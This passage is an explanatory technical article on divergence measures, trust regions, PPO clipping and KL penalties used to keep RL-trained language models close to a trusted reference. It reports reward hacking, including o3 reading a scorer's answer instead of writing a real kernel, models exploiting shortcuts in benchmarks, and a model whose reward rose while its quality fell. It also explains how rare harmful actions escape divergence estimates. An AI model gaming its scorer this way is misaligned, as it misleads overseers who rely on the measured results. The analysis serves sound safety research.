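# What counts as staying close to a trusted model

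## Policies, reference models and measures of distance

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. As a safeguard, many alignment methods let a system improve only while it stays close to something people already trust. This may be the system's previous version, a frozen copy of an earlier model, a set of recorded decisions, or the course events would have taken without the system. Designers measure closeness in quite different ways, so one method can forbid a change that another barely penalizes, even if that change makes a rare, dangerous action a thousand times more likely.

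### Policies, rewards and proxies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is the number earned by a single step, and a trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one run. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write the return of a run as G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its average return over many runs. It can also be calculated by multiplying the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy takes that action there, then adding the results. Those frequencies are the policy's occupancy measure.

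A language model is a policy too. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Theorists often treat the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action, as *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does. Both descriptions fit the same model, but how far it has moved can depend on which one is used.

Designers can rarely write down what they want as a formula, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while doing worse by what the designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a careful definition must also require the proxy to have been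 reasonable to begin with, since training on an unrelated score also ruins performance and nobody would call that hacking. The definition must also set a threshold of true reward below which the result counts as hacked, because a suboptimal outcome is not enough.

METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, gives a clear example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The scorer first computed the correct answer, then compared the kernel's output with it. o3's program traced back through the software that had called it, found the scorer's answer, and returned that.

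Skalse and colleagues show how hard it is to write a proxy that never conflicts with the real goal. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. Training that moves the robot from the second plan to the first raises the proxy score but leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom has no such conflict if the robot follows fixed plans, but conflicts can arise if the robot may choose between plans at random. They proved that over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a non-constant proxy can avoid every conflict with a non-constant true reward only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

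They conclude that anyone who optimizes a reward must prevent hacking by restricting the set of policies or by limiting the optimization. This is the theoretical case for staying close to a trusted policy, but it is weaker than it may look. The theorem covers any set of policies with some "volume", and the policies within a small distance of a trusted one normally form such a set. Conflicts between proxy and goal therefore remain inside the limit, though the limit can bound how much harm they do. The theorem also counts conflicts between policies that training might never visit, so a hackable proxy may in practice go unhacked.

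Models vary widely in how often they hack. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models, all since superseded, multi-step computer tasks that had honest solutions but also contained shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but learned its later behavior mainly from examples instead of reinforcement learning, exploited in 0.6% of runs. This gap suggests that reinforcement learning is the cause but does not isolate it, because the two models differ in their whole later training. Asking a model not to hack is a weak remedy. In METR results that Rogero reprints, a model hacked in 80% of attempts under the original prompt and in 70% when the prompt also said "Please do not reward hack." When the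 prompt instead asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%.

The usual explanation for why distance matters is that the proxy becomes less accurate farther from the starting model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of a limited range of responses. Wu and colleagues explain that the reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike its training data, and that the policy moves toward those responses and gets high scores where the extrapolation is wrong. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in an extremely wrong answer. Near the starting model, responses are at least the kind of text the reward model was trained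 on. Limiting how far the policy can move keeps training in that region, but it also blocks any improvement outside it.

### Four choices

Designers of such a method have to decide which model to measure distance from, what to compare, which formula to use, and how to combine the results over many inputs. They often make some of these choices without discussing them.

The trusted policy is the behavior that people are willing to rely on, at least to avoid particular bad outcomes. The reference policy is whatever a method measures distance from, and it may only approximate the trusted policy. Lambert writes that the reference in RLHF is most often the model after instruction tuning, though it can be a later checkpoint, and that some developers keep the model close to a dataset instead. Other methods measure from logged decisions or from a forecast of what would happen if the system did nothing.

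It also matters whether the reference model changes between training rounds. Rogero retells an episode from OpenAI in which a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona happened to score text higher when it mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which mentioned them more often. If a limit had kept each model close to its predecessor, the reference after the first round would already have mentioned goblins too often.

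The simplest way to compare a new model with a reference model is by the probability each gives to the next token. Small differences per token can become large differences over a whole output, because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new model makes every token of a particular 100-token answer 1.1 times as likely as the reference model does, the whole answer becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. A limit of 1.1 per token is therefore a very loose limit on the whole answer.

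Other methods compare the situations a system ends up in rather than its outputs, since small differences in action can lead to quite different outcomes. Some compare the options that remain afterwards. For example, a robot that has smashed a vase can no longer bring about any future in which the vase is whole. Others compare internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Activations can change while the outputs stay the same, so this comparison may detect a change that comparing outputs misses, or flag one that doesn't matter.

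The measured distance also depends on how the divergence is combined across prompts. The standard RLHF objective, in the form Wu and colleagues give it, averages the divergence over prompts drawn from some distribution. An average can hide a large change. Suppose a new model matches the reference on every prompt except one kind that makes up 1 in 10,000. On those prompts it gives, almost with certainty, a harmful answer that the reference gave with probability 10⁻⁶. The KL divergence (defined below) is about 13.8 on those prompts and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.0014. The average also excludes any prompt outside the distribution, however badly the model behaves on it. Taking the maximum over prompts would give 13.8, but nobody can check every prompt, so in practice the maximum covers only prompts that somebody thought to try or a search found.

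### Four formulas

For a single input, let p(x) be the probability that the new policy gives to action x, and q(x) the probability that the reference gives to it. All the standard formulas use these two lists of numbers.

Total variation distance, or TV, is ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, the total probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent definition in which TV is the largest amount by which the two policies can differ in the probability of any set of actions. If TV is 0.01, no outcome can be more than one percentage point more likely under one policy than under the other. Some authors leave out the ½, which doubles every value.

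KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, is an average of log-ratios:

KL(new‖reference) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

KL(new‖reference) averages over what the new policy does. Exchanging the two policies gives KL(reference‖new) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)], where p is the new policy and q is the reference, and this averages over what the reference does. In the RLHF literature, KL(new‖reference) is called "reverse KL" and KL(reference‖new) is called "forward KL". With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

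The two directions of KL divergence penalize different changes. If the reference splits evenly between two phrasings and the new policy drops one, KL(new‖reference) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(reference‖new) is infinite. If the new policy keeps both phrasings but occasionally does something to which the reference gave zero probability, KL(new‖reference) is infinite, while KL(reference‖new) may be tiny. In general, KL(new‖reference) is infinite when the new policy goes outside the reference's support (the set of actions with nonzero probability), and KL(reference‖new) is infinite when the new policy gives zero probability to any action in that support. Language models normally give every token some probability, so the infinities seldom arise, but the same asymmetry appears in large finite values.

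Chi-squared divergence also averages over the new policy, and it uses the ratio itself where KL uses the logarithm:

χ² = Σ p(x) [p(x)/q(x)] − 1 = Σ [p(x) − q(x)]²/q(x)

Finally, one can use the largest probability ratio instead of an average. This is the maximum of p(x)/q(x) over all actions, and a ratio cap limits it. Under a cap of 2, no action or group of actions can be more than twice as likely under p as under q.

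These quantities are relatives. Gibbs and Su note that TV, KL and chi-squared all have the form Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) for some convex function f, which makes them members of a family called f-divergences. Writing t for the ratio p(x)/q(x), the function is |t − 1|/2 for TV, t ln t for KL and (t − 1)² for chi-squared. The largest ratio falls outside this family but belongs to another one, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that order 1 gives KL, order 2 gives ln(1 + χ²) and infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest ratio. They also prove that the divergence never falls as the order rises. Hence

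KL(new‖reference) ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln(largest ratio)

A cap on the largest ratio therefore also limits chi-squared and KL. The limit on KL in turn limits TV through Pinsker's inequality, which is TV ≤ √(KL/2) in the units used here. None of these guarantees holds in reverse. TV or KL can be small even when the ratio for some action is enormous, if that action is rare enough.

Mathematicians reserve the word "distance" for measures that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Symmetry means that the distance from one policy to another equals the distance back. The triangle inequality means that a detour through a third policy is never shorter than the direct route. TV has both properties, while KL and chi-squared have neither. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) classes TV as a proper distance and KL and chi-squared as "merely divergences". The largest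 ratio is not symmetric, but its logarithm obeys the triangle inequality, since the ratios along a detour multiply and their logarithms add. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), on limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals, gives a more general inequality, of which this one is the limiting case.

The triangle inequality matters when a system changes in several steps. Suppose one update raises the probability of a harmful action from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and a later update raises it to 10⁻³. The KL divergences of the two steps are 0.0004 and 0.0014 nats, which add up to 0.0018, but the KL divergence from start to finish is 0.0059. The gap is far wider with chi-squared, where the steps add up to 0.018 and the whole change measures 1.0. The logarithm of the largest probability ratio adds up exactly in this case, with 4.6 for the first step and 2.3 for the second, for a total of 6.9.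 A developer who adds up the KL or chi-squared values from each step can badly underestimate how far the system has moved from the original model.

### Two changes to the same policy

An example shows how much the formulas' results can differ. A trusted policy has three actions on some input: two harmless phrasings of an answer, each with probability about one half, and a harmful action with probability 10⁻⁶. Policy A raises the harmful action's probability to 10⁻³ and keeps the two phrasings equally likely. Policy B leaves the harmful action at 10⁻⁶ and shifts the phrasings to 70% and 30%.

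| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Larger change | Symmetric? | Triangle inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.001 | 0.2 | B | yes | yes |
| KL(new‖reference), nats | 0.0059 | 0.082 | B | no | no |
| KL(reference‖new), nats | 0.0010 | 0.087 | B | no | no |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 | 0.16 | A | no | no |
| Largest ratio | 1,000 | 1.4 | A | no | yes, for its logarithm |

Policy B is about 200 times as large a change as policy A when measured by TV, but policy A is about 700 times as large a change as policy B when measured by the largest ratio. A limit of 0.01 nats on KL(new‖reference) would allow policy A and reject policy B, and a ratio cap of 2 would do the opposite.

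The measures disagree because they give different weights to one very large ratio on one very rare action. In policy A, the harmful action has a ratio of 1,000 and a reference probability of 10⁻⁶. It contributes 10⁻⁶ × 999/2, or about 0.0005, to TV. It adds 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 × ln 1,000, or 0.0069, to KL(new‖reference), while the phrasings, which become slightly rarer, reduce the total by 0.0010. Chi-squared squares the ratio minus one, so the action contributes 10⁻⁶ × 999², or about 1.0. The largest ratio does not depend on the action's reference probability of 10⁻⁶ at all. At the other extreme, KL(reference‖new) weights the harmful action by its old probability, so almost all of its value in policy A comes from the phrasings losing a thousandth of their probability.

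None of these formulas depends on which action is harmful. If the rare action were a third harmless phrasing, policy A would have the same scores and nobody would mind it. If the rare action does a million points of damage, the expected damage per decision is 1 point under both the trusted policy and policy B, and 1,000 points under policy A. Policy B could be the worse change in another setting, for example if the two phrasings differed in which of two rival suppliers they named first and a buyer relied on an even split.

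The table can be computed exactly because it has only three actions, but a language model has far too many possible outputs to enumerate, so developers estimate the divergence. The usual method, which Lambert sets out in code, is to generate text with the new model, find its log-probability under both the new model and the reference, and average the differences. With 100 samples from policy A, there is a 90% chance that none of them is the harmful action. The estimate is then −0.001 nats, although the true divergence is 0.0059 and KL can never be negative. An estimate of chi-squared from the same samples would also be −0.001, and the largest ratio among them would be just under 1. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful action even once. For policy B, 100 samples are enough to detect the change, and they put its KL at roughly 0.08 nats, give or take 0.04.

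## Trust regions and closeness to the previous version

In reinforcement learning, the most common way to limit change is to keep a policy close to its own previous version. A trust region limits how far one update can move the policy from the version that gathered the data for that update. This is meant to keep training stable, since data from the old policy can predict a new policy's performance only if the two behave similarly, and an update that goes too far can ruin a policy that was working well.

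### Why old data mislead

A training algorithm runs the current policy, records what happens and estimates the advantage of each action. The advantage A(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in situation s and then following the old policy, minus the average return from following the old policy throughout. Write V for the value of a policy and d(s) for the discounted number of times it visits situation s in a run. The performance difference identity, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact effect of changing policies:

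V(new) = V(old) + Σₛ d_new(s) Σₐ new(a|s) A(s, a)

We can't know d_new before running the new policy, so trust-region methods replace it with d_old and call the result the surrogate objective, L(new). L and V have the same value and slope at the old policy, so any sufficiently small step that raises L also raises V, but we can't tell from the slope how small the step has to be.

Suppose an agent decides twice in a row whether to buy something. Buying once scores 1 point, never buying scores 0, and buying twice overdraws the account and scores −10. The old policy buys with probability 0.01 each time, whether or not it has already bought, so its expected score is 0.0188. Buying looks good in its data because the agent almost never bought both times. For a new policy that buys with probability p each time, L is 0.0188 + 1.76(p − 0.01), which rises steadily with p, while the true expected score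 is 2p − 12p². At p = 0.05 the two are still close, at 0.089 and 0.070. At p = 0.5, L is 0.88 and the true expected score is −2.

Kakade and Langford dealt with this by using a new policy that follows the old one with probability 1 − α and a greedier one with probability α. They proved that the gain is at least a term proportional to α minus a penalty that grows roughly with α². A small enough α therefore improves the policy whenever the greedier policy has a positive average advantage in the situations the old policy visits.

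Few practical methods build their policies as mixtures. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any two policies by replacing α with D, the largest TV between them in any situation:

V(new) ≥ L(new) − [4γM/(1 − γ)²] D²

M is the largest absolute advantage. The right-hand side never exceeds V(new), and it equals V(old) when the policy doesn't change. An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't produce a policy whose value is below V(old).

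With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the penalty is 39,600 D², while L can rise above V(old) by at most 200 D. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if D is below about 0.005, which means that the probability of any set of actions changes by no more than half a percentage point in any situation. Schulman and colleagues found such steps too small to be practical. Their working algorithm, TRPO, sets a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of using the penalty, and averages the divergence over the situations the old policy visited instead of taking the maximum. In their experiments the average worked about as well as the maximum, but the proof of steady improvement doesn't cover it. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that there is still a worst-case limit on how much value one update can lose.

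TRPO measures KL(reference‖new). *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the theory permits either direction, because total variation distance is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality bounds it in terms of either KL. The choice matters more for safety, because KL(reference‖new) gives almost no weight to an action that was rare under the reference policy.

### PPO's clipping rule

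TRPO requires expensive calculations for a large network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its explicit limit with a cheaper rule, and PPO and its variants became the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy. Record each action and its probability, and estimate its advantage Â.
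2. Begin adjusting the network. For each recorded action, compute the ratio r of its new probability to its old one, which starts at 1.
3. Maximize the average of min(rÂ, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where clip replaces any r outside the range with the nearer end of it. A typical ε is 0.2.
4. After several passes over the data, discard them, treat the new policy as the old one and start again.

If an action turned out well, raising its probability raises the objective until r reaches 1.2. Above that the objective is flat, so this action's record gives no reason to raise the probability further. If the action turned out badly, lowering its probability raises the objective until r falls to 0.8, and below that the objective is flat again. The minimum in the formula lets training correct mistakes. For example, when a good action has become less likely, the unclipped term applies in full, so training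 can raise the action's probability again.

Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robots, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one robot training produced a policy far worse than the random one.

Clipping doesn't enforce a cap on the ratio, though it resembles one. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost every task they tried, against a supposed limit of 1.2. Clipping removes only the gradient from the clipped sample itself. Because all actions share the network's parameters, gradients from other samples can move the clipped action's ratio further out of range. The conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Clipping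 also ignores every action that wasn't sampled from the old policy. Wang and colleagues proved that the sampled action's ratio can stay in range while KL(reference‖new) becomes infinite, because the new policy reduces another action's probability to zero.

A ratio limit that held for every action would give a proper trust region. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), if no ratio falls below 1 − ε, then KL(reference‖new) is at most −ln(1 − ε), or 0.22 nats for ε = 0.2. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) adds that the improvement guarantee depends on TV, which bounded ratios also limit. Both results assume that the ratios stay bounded, which clipping does not guarantee.

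### Rare tokens and common tokens

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to clipping for a different reason. TV equals half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy. Clipping checks |r − 1| for a single draw, which is a very noisy estimate of that average when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. Raising a token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ gives a ratio of 100, so clipping blocks the change, although it moves only about a thousandth of the total probability. Cutting another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of the total, but clipping allows it because the ratio, 0.808, is just inside the permitted range.

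That second change can also matter for safety. If the token at 0.99 is the first word of a refusal, cutting its probability to 0.8 raises the chance of a different opening from 1% to 20%, and PPO allows this change.

The 2015 bound is useless for language models as it stands. Their training normally doesn't discount later rewards, so γ = 1 and the penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived two replacements for responses of up to T tokens, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute size:

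V(new) − V(old) ≥ L′ − 2R·T(T − 1)·D²

V(new) − V(old) ≥ L′ − 4R·S

L′ is the surrogate estimate of the gain, D is again the largest TV at any point in any response, and S is the sum of the TVs at each token, averaged over responses from the old policy. The authors recommend the second bound for long responses because it avoids the factor of T². But L′ can't exceed 2R·S, so the second bound can only limit the loss, never guarantee an improvement. The first can guarantee one only if D is below 1/(T − 1), or about 0.001 for a response of 1,000 tokens. The TV thresholds in the authors' experiments are far higher, at 0.1 or more, so the case for their algorithm depends on how well it trains.

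The algorithm, DPPO, keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for dropping a sampled token's contribution. It drops the contribution if it would push the token's probability further from its old value and the divergence between the old and new policies at that point exceeds a threshold δ. To save memory, the usual version treats all other tokens as one, so TV becomes the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.15 or 0.2 for TV and 0.05 nats for KL. The cut from 0.99 to 0.80 exceeds that KL threshold and the TV threshold of 0.15, but is below the TV threshold of 0.2 used in most of the large TV runs. In a separate test, training went about as well with a TV threshold of 0.1 or with KL thresholds of up to 0.15 nats.

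Lumping tokens together can only understate the true divergence. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.9 while the remaining 0.1 shifts from harmless alternatives to a harmful one, this version of DPPO measures no change. A more detailed version, which trained about equally well, tracks the 20 most likely tokens, but a token that starts with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would rarely be among them.

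Qi and colleagues first tested DPPO by training a small model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should reach a nearly perfect score. DPPO did, while the methods with no trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates. At most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse, all of them on penalized responses where training had cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates prevented the collapse.

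The choice of reference also mattered. Language-model training often uses one program to generate text and another to compute updates, and rounding differences make the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. A stable run collapsed when divergence was measured from the second program's probabilities instead of the first's.

In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on competition mathematics than GRPO, a PPO variant that rates each response against others to the same prompt. Relaxing the limit on rare tokens accounts for part of the gain. In a separate test, removing the ratio limit for tokens with probability below 0.1 sped up learning considerably. The tokens that clipping blocked most often included numerals, mathematical symbols and words that help a model structure its reasoning, such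 as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus".

### Softer boundaries and other divergences

Several papers published in 2026 make the same criticism of clipping and replace it in different ways. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that DPPO stops pushing a token once it has crossed the boundary but never pulls it back. Its method, DRPO, gradually weakens the push as a token approaches the boundary and reverses it past that point. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings tested, and most of the benefit came from the pull outside the boundary. Training with no trust region sometimes did well, but its accuracy fell in three of the six settings, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17.

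*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) penalizes the variance of r, which equals the chi-squared divergence. The method allows large ratios, with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio. The paper says this is meant to preserve "eureka moments", valuable steps that begin with improbable tokens. It justifies the variance as a stand-in for KL, which is about half as large when two policies are close. The approximation fails when a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, since half the variance is then 0.049 while KL(reference‖new) is 0.0009. The penalty is therefore much more sensitive to rare tokens than the KL limit it is meant to approximate.

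Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, replace r with (1 − α)r + α, as if the new policy had been mixed with the old one. The mixture is closer to the old policy than the new policy is, but people use the unmixed model after training. Nothing in the formula limits how far that model moves, because the objective never goes flat. The method still reached 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so useful training doesn't always need a firm boundary.

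*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to compare the measures directly. It gives a formula for how far a single token's probability can move under any limit on any f-divergence, if all other tokens keep their relative proportions. Moving the probability this way produces the smallest divergence, so the formula gives the widest range the limit allows. The table shows the results for two of the divergences, next to the rules of PPO and DPPO.

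| Limit on one update | A token at 0.00001 may rise to | A token at 0.99 may fall to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.000012 | 0.79 |
| Chi-squared of at most 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.96 |
| KL(reference‖new) of at most 0.1 nats | 0.095 | 0.87 |
| DPPO with TV, δ = 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

The rows for PPO and DPPO show where each rule stops pushing a token's probability, but the probability can overshoot that point. A limit of 0.1 also isn't equally strict for chi-squared and KL. Even so, the largest value in the first column is more than 10,000 times the smallest. Yao and colleagues explain that a TV threshold of δ is the same as a ratio limit of 1 + δ/q for a token whose old probability is q. For the rare token in the table, DPPO therefore replaces a limit of 1.2 with one of about 15,000.

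### What a rare token's rise can mean

This trade-off is sensible for stable learning. When a token's probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, fewer than one decision in a thousand changes, so the old data remain a good guide to average performance. That token may also begin a better line of reasoning. Li and colleagues complain that clipping lets a token with probability 0.08 gain only 0.016 per update, which they consider too little to explore a promising alternative.

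The same rise could come from an agent learning to delete a log file. If the agent faces 1,000 such decisions a day, it goes from deleting the file about once every 100 days to about once a day. A measure that adds up the probability moved counts this the same as any other shift of a thousandth. Researchers who design for exploration want the measure to work this way, but a safety team looking for new dangerous behavior would want nearly the opposite.

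The 2015 theorem makes some allowance for rare disasters. If one action loses a million points, M is huge and the bound permits only tiny changes. The practical algorithms don't make this allowance, because their thresholds stay the same however large the possible loss. Restoring it would help only with harms that are included in the proxy reward and appear in the data. An action with probability 10⁻⁵ turns up on average once in 100,000 opportunities, so there will often be no data for estimating its advantage.

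PPO's clipping is only a weak protection here, so replacing it gives up less than the table suggests. Clipping acts on tokens that the old policy sampled, but a rare token's probability can rise without anyone having sampled it, because training on similar cases changes the shared parameters. Clipping also limits each round separately, so at a factor of 1.2 per round, a token's probability can go from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in 26 rounds while staying within the limit. Spreading the change over 26 rounds does give a monitor more chances to notice it than if it happened in one.

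### How small steps add up

PPO ends each round by making the new policy the reference for the next, and TRPO also starts each round from its latest policy. Neither method compares the current policy with the one training began from, so neither limits how far the policy can move from that starting point over many rounds.

Suppose a policy sets a robot's grip force by drawing from a normal distribution with variance 1. If two such distributions have means m apart, the KL divergence between them is m²/2 nats in either direction. An update of 0.001 nats therefore moves the mean by about 0.045. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 4.47 and the KL divergence from the original policy is 10 nats, although the divergences of the individual updates sum to only 0.1 nats. This is because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means, so 100 equal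 steps in the same direction produce 100² times the divergence of one step.

The final policy behaves very differently from the original. The probability of a force more than 4 units above the original mean rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 68%. The TV between the two policies is 0.97, although the TV between the policies before and after any single update was at most 0.018. To keep the final policy within 0.1 nats of the original in the worst case, each of the 100 updates would have to stay within 0.00001 nats.

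Updates don't always move the mean in the same direction. If each one moved it up or down at random, the expected divergence after 100 steps would be only 0.1 nats. But every update uses the same proxy reward, and if that reward has an exploitable flaw, each update can raise it by moving further in the same direction. Real updates can also be larger than those in this example. When Schulman and colleagues plotted PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot, the divergence was about 0.02 nats.

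A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can restrain this drift, and many language-model methods add one to their trust region, though several newer ones don't. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* omits it to focus on the task reward. Dwyer and colleagues set its weight to zero, a setting they also found in popular software, where it saves memory and time. Without the penalty, the trust region is the only limit on change, and it moves with the model.

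### Steady improvement on the wrong score

A trust region protects against a sudden loss of measured reward. Its exact form rules out any loss from one update to the next, and the forms used in practice make a large loss unlikely. But the measured reward is a proxy, and a policy that gradually learns to exploit a flaw in the proxy satisfies the guarantee at every step, because its measured reward keeps rising. If the exploit starts as a rare behavior, a trust region based on total variation (TV) also lets it spread quickly.

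Qi and colleagues ran into this themselves when they used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model. They tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor. After 150 steps, the model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, had risen from 59% to 81%. By step 450 its reward had climbed further, from 51 to 70, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attributed this decline to reward hacking. DPPO's limit had been in force the whole time and had not prevented the decline, so they used the AlpacaEval results to choose which checkpoint to report, the one from step 150.

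## KL penalties and closeness to a fixed reference model

Unlike a trust region, a penalty for distance from a frozen reference model discourages slow drift, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved in total, not on how many steps it took. In RLHF, the penalty is normally KL(new‖reference) multiplied by a coefficient, β.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training tries to maximize

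average of r(y) − β · KL(new‖reference)

Here y is a whole response, r(y) is its proxy reward, and the average is over responses the new policy produces. β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives the best possible policy under this objective. Let p be the new policy and q the reference.

1. KL is the average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] over the new policy's responses, so the objective is the average of r(y) − β ln[p(y)/q(y)].
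2. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize, the average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] − r(y)/β.
3. Define a new distribution p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize is then KL(p‖p\*) − ln Z.
4. Z doesn't depend on p, and KL is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore p\*.

Each response's probability at the optimum is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, but any other response can become likely if its reward is high enough.

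In the earlier example, the trusted policy does something harmful with probability 10⁻⁶. If a flawed reward model scores the harmful action half a point above the two harmless phrasings, the optimum at β = 0.1 raises the harmful action's probability to about 1 in 7,000. At β = 0.05 the probability is 2%, and at β = 0.02 the action is practically certain. The objective does cap the probability ratio when rewards are bounded. If they differ by at most B, no response can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as under the reference. But with B = 1 and β = 0.05, that cap is a factor of 485 million.

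Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. That would ruin a language model even if the reward were perfect, since people want varied text and usable estimates of uncertainty. They also cite a method that works about as well by minimizing a divergence from a target distribution, without using reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence explains the success of RLHF more than the pursuit of reward does.

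On this reading, a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ is 13.8 nats of evidence against an action, and a reward advantage of 13.8β cancels it. At β = 0.05, that advantage is 0.69 points. Bayesian updating gives sensible results when the evidence is sound, but the evidence here is the proxy reward, and the update gives its mistakes as much weight as its correct judgments. The formula also describes only the result of perfect training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain some regularities of real training runs, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of KL.

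### From tokens to whole responses

Training software estimates the KL from generated text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model scores the finished response once and the penalty applies at every token. The penalty for a token is β times the difference between its log-probability under the new model and under the reference. PPO traditionally subtracts this penalty from the reward, while Lambert explains that GRPO adds the penalty directly to the training loss.

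The log-difference for a single token is noisy and often negative. Many programs therefore use a different estimator, u − 1 − ln u, where u is the token's reference probability divided by its new probability (*DeepTool*, 2026). This is never negative, and it has the right average because u averages 1 over the new policy's samples. However, it doesn't help when the samples miss a rare action. In the earlier example, where 100 samples missed a harmful action that had become a thousand times as likely, the plain average was −0.001 nats. A KL divergence can't be negative, so that value might make someone suspicious. The second estimator gives 0.0000005 nats, which would suggest that the model has barely changed.

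The samples can also come from a slightly older version of the model, because GRPO may update the model several times on one batch of text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) removes the resulting bias from the KL estimate by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the older version.

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses from the new policy. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats. With that much divergence, the model could always produce a response that the reference would give only once in about 22,000 attempts. A limit on KL is therefore hard to interpret without a response length.

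Averaging KL divergence over tokens also hides where a change lies. Suppose the new model always opens a 1,000-token response with a decision that the reference would make once in 1,000 attempts, then continues exactly as the reference would. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats in total, or 0.0069 per token. Slight changes in wording throughout the response could produce the same average.

### How much divergence a proxy can bear

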